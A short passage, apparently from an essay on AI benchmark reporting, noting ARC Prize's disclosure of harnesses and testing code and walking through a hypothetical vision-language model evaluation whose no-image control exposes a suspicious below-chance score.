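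ARC Prize already publishes much of this for ARC-AGI-3. It promises in its testing policy to label the harness for each result, and it releases the testing code, model settings and game replays. Repeated runs would also help, especially for models only a few points apart.

The conclusion should be no broader than the experiment. Suppose a VLM scores 31% on four-option questions with the baseline prompt. The evaluator tries 40 prompts and uses 300 separate questions to choose one, which scores 36% on the test. Fine-tuning on 2,000 examples raises the score to 41%. When the evaluator removes the images, the fine-tuned model scores 12%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so something has clearly gone wrong with that figure. A report that included this control would let readers notice the problem.
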